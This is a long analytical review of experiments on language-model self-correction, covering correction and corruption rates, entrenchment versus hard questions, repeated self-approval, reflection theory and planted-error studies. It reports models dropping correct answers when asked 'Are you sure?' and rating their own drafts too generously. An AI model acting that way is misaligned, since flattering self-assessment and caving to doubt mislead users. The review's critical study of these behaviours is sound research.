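Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", since no number of rounds can raise accuracy above c/(c + g). That seems too strong. The limit applies to one model with one prompt on one set of questions, and a model that rarely spoiled right answers would have a high limit even with a mediocre correction rate. If it corrected 20% of its wrong answers each round and spoiled 0.5% of its right ones (c = 0.20, g = 0.005), the limit would be about 98%.

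### Why a falling correction rate does not prove entrenchment

Even if constant rates mean that no errors are becoming entrenched, a correction rate that falls from round to round does not necessarily mean that some are, because it can fall for a more ordinary reason.

Suppose a model has made 30 errors. Ten are easy, and each of these has a 60% chance of being fixed in any round of revision. The other 20 are hard, and each has a 5% chance per round. These chances never change, so an error is no harder to fix in round three than it was in round one. For simplicity, assume revision never makes a right answer wrong.

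| Round | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Expected number fixed | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 7.0 of 30 | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 19 | 3.35 of 23 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18.05 | 1.86 of 19.65 | 9% |

The overall correction rate drops by more than half in two rounds and eventually approaches 5%, because revision removes the easy errors first and leaves a growing share of hard ones. A researcher who plotted only the last column could easily conclude that the model had become anchored to its drafts, even though the example includes no anchoring.

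Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin's *Heterogeneity's ruses* (1985) describes how the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so death rates for a whole population can follow a very different pattern from the risk to any individual. Economists have the same difficulty with unemployment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, perhaps because unemployment damages their prospects, or perhaps because some people had poorer prospects all along. James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) traces the problem to research on accident proneness, where Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that separating the two explanations requires data on individuals over time, rather than only totals for the group.

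Published results for AI systems include curves of this shape. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports on agents that work with images and can retry a failed task. About 62% of tasks had succeeded after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt therefore solved about 21% of the tasks still unsolved, the third about 17%, and the fourth and fifth roughly 8% each, which is close to the invented example. The paper attributes the plateau to agents reusing their earlier plans with small changes, which it observed after the third attempt. This may well be right, but an agent faced with a task it can't do might also produce the same few plans if it started afresh each time, and the curve is consistent with both explanations.

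There are also good reasons to expect a model's errors to differ in difficulty. Bilal and colleagues use a model in which an answer can go wrong in two ways. The model's "intended" answer is correct with probability λ, and with probability h a slip turns the intended answer into one of the other k − 1 possibilities. The chance of a right answer is then

λ(1 − h) + h(1 − λ)/(k − 1)

With λ = 0.80, h = 0.10 and five possible answers, that is 72.5%. A second pass might correct most of the slips, since a slip is unlikely to happen in the same way twice. It would do little about the 20% of questions on which the intended answer was wrong. If Maria's model had multiplied 30 by 50p and written £16, almost any review would have caught the mistake, but misreading the question is harder to catch.

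*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers some support from real models, though old ones. GPT-3.5's errors on school mathematics were mostly in calculation, and it corrected 27% of them in one revision. DeepSeek's chat model was far more accurate, but it corrected 17% of its errors, which were mostly in interpretation and logic. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could easily be chance, and the models classified their own errors. If the pattern holds generally, better models will have more difficulty gaining from revision for two reasons. They must correct a larger share of their errors to keep revision from lowering their accuracy, and the errors they still make are the ones they are least likely to correct.

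Mixed difficulty also makes it risky to apply measured rates to a new set of questions. Reitich had models solve arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity after seeing another model's solution. Rates averaged over all five levels predicted accuracy on new problems to within a percentage point, as long as the mix of levels stayed the same. On test sets drawn from a single level, the predictions missed by 7 points on average, or by about 4 when Reitich used separate rates for each level. Separate rates also helped when Reitich added a second step, in which another model checked and fixed the answers from the first. On one group of problems, averaged rates overestimated the final accuracy by 12 points, and separate rates reduced that error to 2 points.

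When revision corrupts a correct answer to an easy question, it creates an error that the next round can probably fix. A steady supply of these errors keeps the overall correction rate up. The rate can therefore stay constant even when some errors are harder to fix than others, just as it can fall without entrenchment.

A control that restarts the same questions from scratch shows whether errors persist because of entrenchment or because the questions are hard. In the example, an average of 19.65 errors remain at the start of round three, and revision fixes 9% of them. If fresh attempts at those questions also get 9% right, the questions are hard. If fresh attempts get 25% right, entrenchment accounts for the 16-point difference.

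The restarts should cover the same questions as the round-three revisions. Fresh attempts at all 30 original errors might succeed 23% of the time, and comparing that with the 9% from round three would show a large entrenchment effect where none exists. Each question also needs several restarts, since a model may fail a single attempt by bad luck. Questions the model first answered correctly need restarts too, because a model that solves a question four times out of five will sometimes get it wrong on a fresh attempt, even without critique.

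Cheng and colleagues compared revision with a vote among several fresh attempts, using one open model. Accuracy fell over successive revisions, while the vote's accuracy improved. The comparison is a sensible test of which method to use, but as a measure of entrenchment it overstates the advantage of restarting, because a vote pools several answers and will often beat a single fresh attempt.

### What repeated approval is worth

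So far the reviewer has been changing answers, but often it changes nothing and the answer passes one review after another, as Maria's £15 did. People naturally become more confident in an answer after three passed checks than after one, and whether they should depends on how the checks relate to each other.

In a simple example, a reviewer passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and 70 out of 100 answers are right to begin with. A reviewer this lenient is plausible, since ChatGPT approved nearly all its own mathematics in the *Self-Refine* experiments.

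| Reviews passed | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| One | 63 | 18 | 78% |
| Three, all independent | 51 | 6.5 | 89% |
| Three copies of one judgement | 63 | 18 | 78% |

Under Bayes' rule, the starting odds that the answer is right are 7 to 3, and an approval is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Three independent approvals multiply the odds by 1.5 three times. If the later reviews only repeat the first judgement, they would approve whether the answer was right or wrong, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they leave the odds unchanged. Ten independent approvals would justify more than 99% confidence in the answer, but if the last nine only repeat the first, the justified confidence stays at 78%.

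Real reviews probably fall between these extremes. If three approvals are equally likely to be independent or copies, the answer is right about 82% of the time.

Running each review in a new conversation doesn't guarantee independence. A reviewer that passes 60% of wrong answers might have a 60% chance of missing any given error, in which case a few more reviews will catch most of them. Or it might always miss the same 60% of errors and always catch the other 40%, in which case more reviews would add nothing. The overall pass rate is the same in both cases, but a simple test can distinguish them. The reviewer judges a batch of known wrong answers three times each, and we count how many pass all three reviews. About 22% would pass (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if the reviews were independent, and 60% would pass if the reviewer always missed the same errors.

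Some evidence suggests that a model's repeated judgements of its own work are closer to copies of one another than to independent judgements. Bilal and colleagues grouped attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, by the similarity of their reasoning. On average, two attempts at a problem fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 attempts into only about 2.5. This suggests that asking the same model again often produces the same reasoning, although the attempts were solutions rather than reviews, and similar solutions can still reach different answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes Tsui's related finding that models can correct an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else and still miss the identical error in their own output. Testing such a model on other people's answers would overestimate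 how well it catches its own errors.

The same reasoning applies to a patient's notes. If three clinicians have each copied forward the word "vasculitis", the diagnosis still rests on one judgement. A fourth clinician who counts the entries as agreement will be overconfident. Diagnostic momentum could build in this way even if nobody reasons badly about the patient.

### How early a critique finds the error

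The equations above treat each answer as either right or wrong, but a critique can also identify the step where the reasoning went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) works out when that information makes a series of attempts better than the same number of independent ones.

One model represents a solution as a path of n steps through a branching tree, with at most W possible next steps at each point. In Maria's problem, one branch at the start leads to working out how many boxes she must buy, and another leads to the price of a single pen. Any work done after taking the wrong branch is wasted, even if the arithmetic is careful. Even with a decent chance of choosing correctly at each step, the chance of getting every step right can be tiny. With a 50% chance at each of 20 steps, a fresh attempt succeeds about once in a million tries.

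In their model, failed attempts remain available to the AI. After each failure, a reflection marks one step as invalid, and every mark reduces the odds of taking that step again by a fixed factor. The earlier the marked step is in the path, the larger the section of the tree that the AI becomes less likely to enter, and a mark near the end affects very little of the tree.

The first negative result assumes that reflection marks only steps in the second half of an n-step path until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, and that every wrong partial solution in the first half can continue in at least two ways. Under these assumptions, the chance of choosing the correct first step does not change for 2^(n/2) failed attempts. This is because marking a step lowers the odds of that step but not of the steps that led to it. A wrong first step leads to at least 2^(n/2) wrong late steps, and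 each failure can eliminate only one. For a 40-step solution, reflection could therefore correct late steps for over a million failed attempts without making a wrong first step any less likely.

A loop like this one shows no entrenchment when compared with restarts. It is as likely to make a good start as a fresh attempt is, so the critiques neither helped nor harmed it.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection raises the odds of a wrong step because it looks correct, the chance of reaching a right solution falls. Suppose a model takes the correct first step 30% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. If a favourable critique doubles the relative weight of the wrong step, the chance of the correct one drops to 0.3/(0.3 + 1.4), or about 18%. The model would then do better to start again without the critique, which counts as entrenchment. A report of "no errors" on Maria's £15 would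 have this effect if it made the model more likely to price the pens singly next time.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating bad steps is much safer than reinforcing good ones. The algebra doesn't quite establish this, because blaming a correct step lowers the chance of success for the same reason that reinforcing a wrong one does. Their argument depends on a further claim that a model can often recognise a wrong step but can't confirm a correct one without solving the problem. This is plausible in mathematics, where a contradiction can expose an error, but less obviously true in diagnosis.

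Their main theorem covers the favourable case, in which reflection can find the earliest wrong step. The number of attempts needed to reach a correct solution is then at most about

nWm + (nW/rη) × log(1/s) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

leaving out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors. Here m is how many times a mistake must recur before reflection can recognise it, r is the chance that it then does, η is how strongly a mark counts against a step, s is the smallest chance of a correct next step after a correct beginning, and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. The important thing is what is missing. The number of steps n appears only as a multiplier and never as an exponent, so the search is polynomial rather than exponential in the length of the solution.

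A correct path of n steps, with W wrong options at each step, has only nW possible first mistakes. With 20 steps and five wrong options at each, there are 100. If the model avoids a mistake after it has been marked ten times, and reflection finds the earliest mistake half the time, about 2,000 failed attempts are enough to deal with all 100. Fresh attempts with a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each step would need about a million tries. For 40 steps, the figures are roughly 4,000 and a trillion.

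Reflection doesn't have to be perfect. Wolf and colleagues show that if it sometimes marks correct steps as errors, the work required rises in proportion to how often it does so. Finding errors late adds far more work. With five options per step, reflection that can be up to three steps late may multiply the main term for the amount of work by 1 + 5 + 25 + 125, or 156. This also assumes that after reflection marks the later steps, it works back to the first error.

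They also calculate how much a mark against a step should lower confidence in it. If reflection is right three times out of four, the odds that the marked step is correct should be divided by three. If it is right only half the time, the mark should be ignored. This is Bayes' rule again, and as with repeated approvals, several marks against a step should add up only if reflection's mistakes are independent each time.

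The theorem depends on assumptions that a real loop may not meet. The model must always have some chance of taking a correct next step from a correct beginning, or no amount of feedback will help. Reflection must become able to find the earliest error after the error has appeared often enough, and its marks must change what the model does next. A new attempt may resume from any earlier partial solution that contains no step the reflection has already rejected.

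Wolf and colleagues tested these assumptions. When they inserted a mistake into chains of arithmetic and algebra, a small model, Qwen-3-4B, often identified the first wrong step, though it was sometimes late. The rule about rejected steps held less well. In failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, between 28% and 83% of the reasoning traces returned to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected, depending on the model and how they sampled from it. Larger models did this less, though the largest tested had only 14 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues regard this circling as a major reason why searches fail.

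In this set-up, reflection examines only failed attempts, and the process ends as soon as a correct one appears. This especially favours the loop because it relies on something outside the model's own critique to identify success. That is reasonable where a computer can check the answer. In intrinsic self-correction, which has no external check, a model could produce the right solution on its fortieth attempt, fail to identify it as correct and change it on the forty-first.

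## Experiments that compare answers before and after self-review

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. Other models' scores fell further. Llama 2 dropped from 62% to 36.5% after two reviews on the same kind of problem, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

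Wrong answers that survive revision can't lower a score, so these falls came from right answers that were changed to wrong ones. After two rounds of self-review on arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 had kept 74.7% of its first answers, but among the rest, it had changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible enough that a prompt to review an answer pushes the model towards one of them. They also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score.

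Most before-and-after experiments don't also have the model answer the same questions again from scratch, so they are much better at counting correct answers that become wrong after self-review than at showing whether the errors that remain are entrenched.

### How early experiments overstated the gains

Oracle stopping hides spoiled answers and also rewards guessing on multiple-choice questions. With it, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. Each question has five options. A model told that its answer was wrong could pick at random from the other four and, if that failed, from the remaining three. It would find the right option half the time, so random guessing alone would have raised the score to about 88%.

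A weak first prompt also makes revision look better than it is, because the review supplies instructions that the model should have had at the start. One of the tasks in *Self-Refine* was to write a sentence using all the words on a list. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the missing instructions into the first prompt, the model's initial answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

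Kamoi and colleagues found unrealistic and unfair designs across the literature. They call a design unrealistic if it uses information that a real user lacks, and unfair if the first attempt is weaker than it could easily have been. In *Self-Refine*, some of the prompts for the first attempt contained worked examples with the wrong labels, while the prompts for revision were sound. Studies of harmful text often didn't ask for harmless text until the revision stage, and some studies of factual questions let the model use a search engine only while revising. An unfair design can show that a finished system works well, but not that a model can improve on its own best effort.

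Kamoi and colleagues expected self-correction to work where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

### Large gains where answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this idea on newer models. They ran five models on six benchmarks, with one revision of each answer and no outside feedback. (For the strongest of the five, Gemini Pro, they had to switch versions partway through.)

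Checking an answer is unusually easy in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A SAT problem lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and the solver has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. One problem in the experiment had 19 variables and 40 conditions, which allows more than 500,000 possible answers, but checking any one of them takes only 40 short steps. The revision prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one. A similar instruction might have helped Maria's model, which never went back to the condition about splitting boxes.

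Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 60.68% of the 234 SAT problems at first and 82.91% after revising. It corrected 53 of its 92 wrong answers and made only 1 of its 142 right answers wrong. On average, revision removed about 66% of each model's errors.

The same models had much less success elsewhere. Two of the other sets of questions came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, and one came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Stav and colleagues report each kind of change as a share of all the questions, which makes the losses look small when few answers were right to begin with. Dividing by the number of wrong or right first answers gives the correction rate and the corruption rate, in that order:

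| Model | SAT | Reasoning puzzles, open answers | Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | Expert questions, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / <1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / <1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
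| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / <1% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice puzzles after self-review than before it. Haiku corrected a larger share of its errors there than on the open puzzles, but it also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that its score didn't improve.

On the expert questions, all five models raised their scores, even though four of them changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores could still rise because they had few right answers to lose, between 9.5% and 16.5% of 200 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers, kept 5 of them and gained 22 new ones, so its score rose from 11% to 13.5%. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right, and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong. Those two rates would be equal if the second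 answer had nothing to do with the first, and they are close enough that Haiku's review was more like guessing again than correcting its work.

On SAT, by contrast, revising was clearly better than trying again. Revision scored 83%, whereas a fresh attempt by Flash Lite with the same prompt should score about 61% again, because it would lose some right answers while fixing some wrong ones. This doesn't rule out entrenchment, because Stav and colleagues ran no fresh attempts at the 92 problems that Flash Lite first got wrong.

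Weak first prompts may account for part of the gain on the reasoning puzzles. Stav and colleagues first told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", or to answer with one letter, and then allowed it to think step by step when revising. They checked that revision added no hidden answers or new facts about the task, but being allowed to reason step by step is also an advantage. The expert questions don't have this problem, since the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt.

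Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate all 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle to see whether ease of checking mattered. Average gains were larger for puzzles whose answers are easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and for puzzles that need more reasoning (0.54). "Zebra" puzzles, which ask who lives in which house and owns which pet, gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. However, ease of checking did not always predict the gain. The raters considered zebra puzzles harder to check than most, and the kind they considered easiest to check gained only 3.1 points.

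The other three benchmarks were word games, which often have no single right answer. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues when it reviewed them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent changes aren't harmful in themselves. In Wordle and Hangman, the revision prompt attributed the first guess to "another player", which may have made errors easier to spot, as in Tsui's experiments.

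### Whether better models correct fewer of their errors

Li claims that more accurate models are worse at correcting themselves, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. On Li's 500 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's chat model got 94% right and corrected 17% of its errors, GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 29%. Gemini Pro doesn't fit this claim well, because it fixed all seven of its SAT errors.

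DeepSeek made so few errors that the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The newer models that Stav and colleagues tested show no consistent pattern. Gemini Pro was the most accurate of the five, and it had the lowest correction rate on the open puzzles, the second highest on the multiple-choice puzzles and the highest on SAT. It was more consistent at keeping right answers, and no other model had a lower corruption rate on any of the four sets. Keeping right answers probably matters more than correcting wrong ones for a model that is usually right.

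Li gave the models only their wrong answers to revise, so the experiment doesn't measure a corruption rate and can't show whether any model would gain overall. When asked whether a solution was correct, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. These figures are also hard to interpret, because a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it probably fixed many of them just by solving the problem again.

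Li then showed each model its own guess about where the error was. Correction rates fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, perhaps because a bad guess anchored the models to the wrong step. Li describes these hints as harmful to all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with them and five without.

With up to three rounds of reflection, the correction rates were 68% for GPT-3.5, 61% for Claude 3 Haiku and 20% for DeepSeek. These scores take the best of the three rounds, which can only be identified with the answer key. Three independent tries with a 27% chance each would produce at least one success 61% of the time, so much of GPT-3.5's improvement may come from having more chances.

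### Models that abandon right answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, put 3,270 yes-or-no questions to seven models and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Every model's accuracy fell. Llama 3.1 8B changed 58.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy dropped from 69.6% to 49.2%, about chance. GPT-4o changed 11.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, changed 13.2%.

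The same figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B fixed about 67% of its errors, so those errors weren't entrenched. It changed its answer roughly three times in five, whether the answer was right or wrong, and on a yes-or-no question any change to a wrong answer makes it right. GPT-4o fixed about 29% of its errors, which suggests it could partly identify which answers were doubtful. But it had answered 84% of the questions correctly before review, so it would have had to fix about 60% of its errors to offset the correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

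When the researchers kept asking for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama models favoured the right answer at each layer. The pattern after "Are you sure?" was very similar to the pattern after "You are wrong." Asking these models to check an answer may therefore affect them much like telling them it is wrong.

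Repeating the question at the end of the prompt made the models less likely to abandon right answers. GPT-4o then changed 6.0% of its right answers to wrong ones, though Llama 3.1 8B still changed 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on four to ten examples in which a model kept a right answer after the challenge. After this training, the models kept all their right answers on the yes-or-no questions. But Llama 3.1 8B also kept almost all its wrong answers. It finished only 0.7 points above its first score, which means it corrected about 2% of its errors, down from 67%. GPT-4o still corrected about 25% of its errors.

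The losses were larger on a longer task. *Reflexion* had done well in a text-based game of household tasks by scoring each attempt. In the same game, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of the tasks at first and 14.2% after reviewing its own attempts without a score.

### Models that keep wrong ones

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for self-bias, the tendency of a model to favour text it has generated itself. They found it in all six, in translation, mathematics and writing under constraints. Refinement made the text more fluent and easier to understand, but it also increased the bias. A model's rising ratings of its own drafts are therefore poor evidence that the drafts are getting more accurate. Larger models had less self-bias, and accurate outside feedback also reduced it.

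Self-bias and wavering may be compatible. A model can grade its own translation generously and still abandon a correct answer when a user asks whether it is sure, because grading a translation and responding to a user's doubt are different tasks.

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, tested whether answer format affects self-correction. They gave six models the same questions with and without a list of options, followed by five rounds of review in which the models could see their earlier answers. They report that models rarely changed a multiple-choice answer, so both right and wrong answers tended to persist. Open-ended answers changed more often, usually for the better in the first round or two and increasingly for the worse after that.

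One of the questions asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right answer is that there is no such church. Llama 3.1 8B first chose a wrong option. It then switched to another, which stated that 95% of Mexicans are Catholics, and kept it for four rounds before choosing the right one in the fifth. Without options, it first answered the Roman Catholic Church and reached "None" by the third round.

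Scores changed less than this account suggests. Most models finished within a few points of where they started, a difference of only a few questions in sets of about 100. Among the exceptions, Qwen2.5 3B fell from 81% to 68% on open factual questions. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to keep their answers to inertia in the internal scores for each option, but they report no measurements of those scores and no comparison with fresh attempts.

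Multiple-choice answers aren't always stable either. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one round of review, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its correct answers to the multiple-choice puzzles to wrong ones. In both experiments, the model wrote a separate critique before answering again, whereas Rahmani and colleagues only asked the model to review its previous responses. How the prompt asks for a review may matter more than whether the question is multiple-choice.

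Long loops also give mixed results. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran twelve-turn conversations in which they repeatedly asked models to improve their work. The best models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, solved up to 90% of the coding problems on the first turn and often almost none by the fourth. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hard mathematics rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the twelve turns, and to about 82% when asked to explain each step in more detail.

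The experiment's design probably explains much of the collapse in coding. After the first turn, the models saw only their previous output and not the original task, so they had no way to notice if a program drifted from its requirements. The rise in mathematics is better evidence that early errors needn't be permanent, but it was measured on only 50 problems, and another AI model graded the answers.

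### Refining an answer or asking again

A self-review loop calls a model several times, and a developer could instead use those calls to generate fresh answers and take the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared this voting method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to school mathematics problems. A single answer scored 76.7%. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

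Bilal and colleagues combined the two methods. Their procedure makes eight separate attempts at a problem, puts each through four rounds of critique and correction, and then takes a vote. They compared it with a vote among eight unrefined attempts, using four small open models and five mathematics tests:

| Model | Average with plain vote | Average with refinement, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
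| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

The largest gain was on the MATH500 test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0%. Very little of it came from criticism. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step and let the model just continue and rewrite its attempts, it still scored 55.6%. Some of its first attempts may have been unfinished rather than wrong, in which case more room to write would have helped even if the model found no errors.

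Individual attempts didn't reliably improve. For some models and rounds, correction turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but the vote hid much of this damage because the attempts seldom all made the same mistake. In one geometry problem, five of the eight attempts ended on the right answer, 28°, and so did the vote. One of the other attempts had been right after the second and third rounds but then changed to 112°, while another followed a wrong line of reasoning throughout and ended on 152°. Bilal and colleagues present one of the five successful attempts as a good example of how critique works, but its answer was 28° from the first round, and the critique that prompted it to rebuild its reasoning proposed an equation that would make the angle negative.

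Refinement also uses far more compute than the plain vote in this comparison. Each round takes three calls to the model, and eight refined attempts need 104 calls in total, while the plain vote needs 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets weren't equal. They expect extra votes to add little, because new attempts mostly repeat earlier reasoning, but they didn't test refinement against a vote among about 100 fresh attempts.

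## Experiments that plant an error and watch for recovery

Experiments that score a model before and after revision usually can't show whether its errors are entrenched, because they don't also have the model start over without its earlier reasoning. Researchers can make that comparison by planting an error. They give a model wrong reasoning on questions it can often solve, then compare its accuracy with how well it does from scratch. The Swiss trial did much the same with a wrong diagnosis.

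These experiments score a model on the same questions with and without a planted error, so the gap between the two scores directly measures entrenchment. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), for instance, a model counts as fully able to recover only if it scores at least as well with an unhelpful thought planted in its reasoning as without one. The drawback is that someone else chooses the error, and a model may treat it differently from its own mistakes.

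### Wrong drafts in view

Cheng and colleagues call the harm done by earlier wrong answers "contextual drag", and they measured it in 11 models on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were problem sets from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The other four were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, code-reading exercises, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. All 11 were reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. To limit cost, the researchers tested the three proprietary models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, only on the mathematics.

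The drafts were real wrong answers from the three open models that did best on each task. The filter described earlier removed hopelessly hard questions and also very easy ones, which would have yielded few believable wrong drafts. It left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and 653 of the 1,362 puzzles. The results therefore apply to moderately hard questions, and the drop across a whole test would probably be smaller.

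When shown a draft, the model had to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a full solution. Each model answered every question 16 times in each condition. The table shows accuracy with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts, in that order.

| Model | AIME 2024 | General knowledge | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 / 98.8 / 95.0 | not tested | not tested |
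| GPT-5 | 88.8 / 88.1 / 86.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 / 67.5 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 32.7 / 20.1 | 79.5 / 56.7 / 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 / 43.8 / 43.8 | 67.6 / 42.3 / 31.6 | 77.3 / 56.9 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 / 41.3 / 30.0 | 70.6 / 40.5 / 22.0 | 78.5 / 43.4 / 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 / 17.5 / 21.3 | 58.9 / 22.7 / 12.8 | 78.3 / 41.6 / 39.3 |

On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave 83 right answers out of 160 from scratch and 28 when given a wrong draft. The AIME sample was only ten questions, but the model's accuracy fell slightly more on the general-knowledge questions and the puzzles, which number in the hundreds. Extra attempts didn't make up for the wrong draft. Given five tries at each AIME question, the model found the right answer at least once 83% of the time from scratch and 40% with a wrong draft.

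A few scores went up. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 21.9% of the problems from scratch and 27.0% when given two wrong drafts. The drafts came from stronger models, and a stronger model's failed attempt may contain something useful for a model that seldom solves the problem itself.

Gemini 3 Pro got 158 of its 160 AIME answers right (98.75%) both from scratch and with one wrong draft. This may be weak evidence that it resists bad drafts, because Cheng and colleagues chose questions that were moderately hard for open models, and these were easy for Gemini. GPT-5 provides a slightly better test because it had some difficulty with the HMMT 2024 problems, solving 76.6% from scratch and 77.7% with a wrong draft. On HMMT 2025, though, its score fell from 91.1% from scratch to 84.8% with a wrong draft. Newer models may lose even less, but testing this would require harder questions.

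### Rejecting a draft and still following it

Telling models that the draft was wrong repaired most of the damage for some models, but not all. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a prompt that repeatedly called the draft incorrect, supplied the verdict and warned the model not to copy the answer. GPT-OSS-20B's score on the Game of 24 rose from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to its 78.3% from scratch. Qwen3-8B recovered less, from 32.9% to 48.9%, compared with 76.3% from scratch. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on all four mathematics sets when the wrong draft was labelled as incorrect. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft to 25.0% with a labelled one.

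Results on the multiple-choice questions were mixed, though the label should help there by ruling out one option. On general knowledge, five of the six models tested scored higher than their clean restarts, Qwen3-32B by about 10 points. On science, all six scored lower than their clean restarts, by between 1 and 15 points.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. In those cases, Nemotron-32B, an open model from Nvidia, scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9% from scratch. Looking only at these cases inflates the scores, because an attempt that finds the draft's error is likely to be good in other ways. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse after rejecting a draft than when it had never seen one.

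Some of that damage seems to come from the checking. The clean restart used a short prompt, whereas the prompt with a draft included an instruction to review it and give a verdict before the solution. When Cheng and colleagues kept the wrong draft but removed the review instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's score on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%. Its score from scratch was 58.6%, so removing the instruction recovered more than half of the loss. The review helped Nemotron-32B on the science questions, where it scored 49.4% with the review and 39.4% without it. But the paper's most dramatic numbers come from GPT-OSS-20B, and they overstate the effect of a wrong draft alone.

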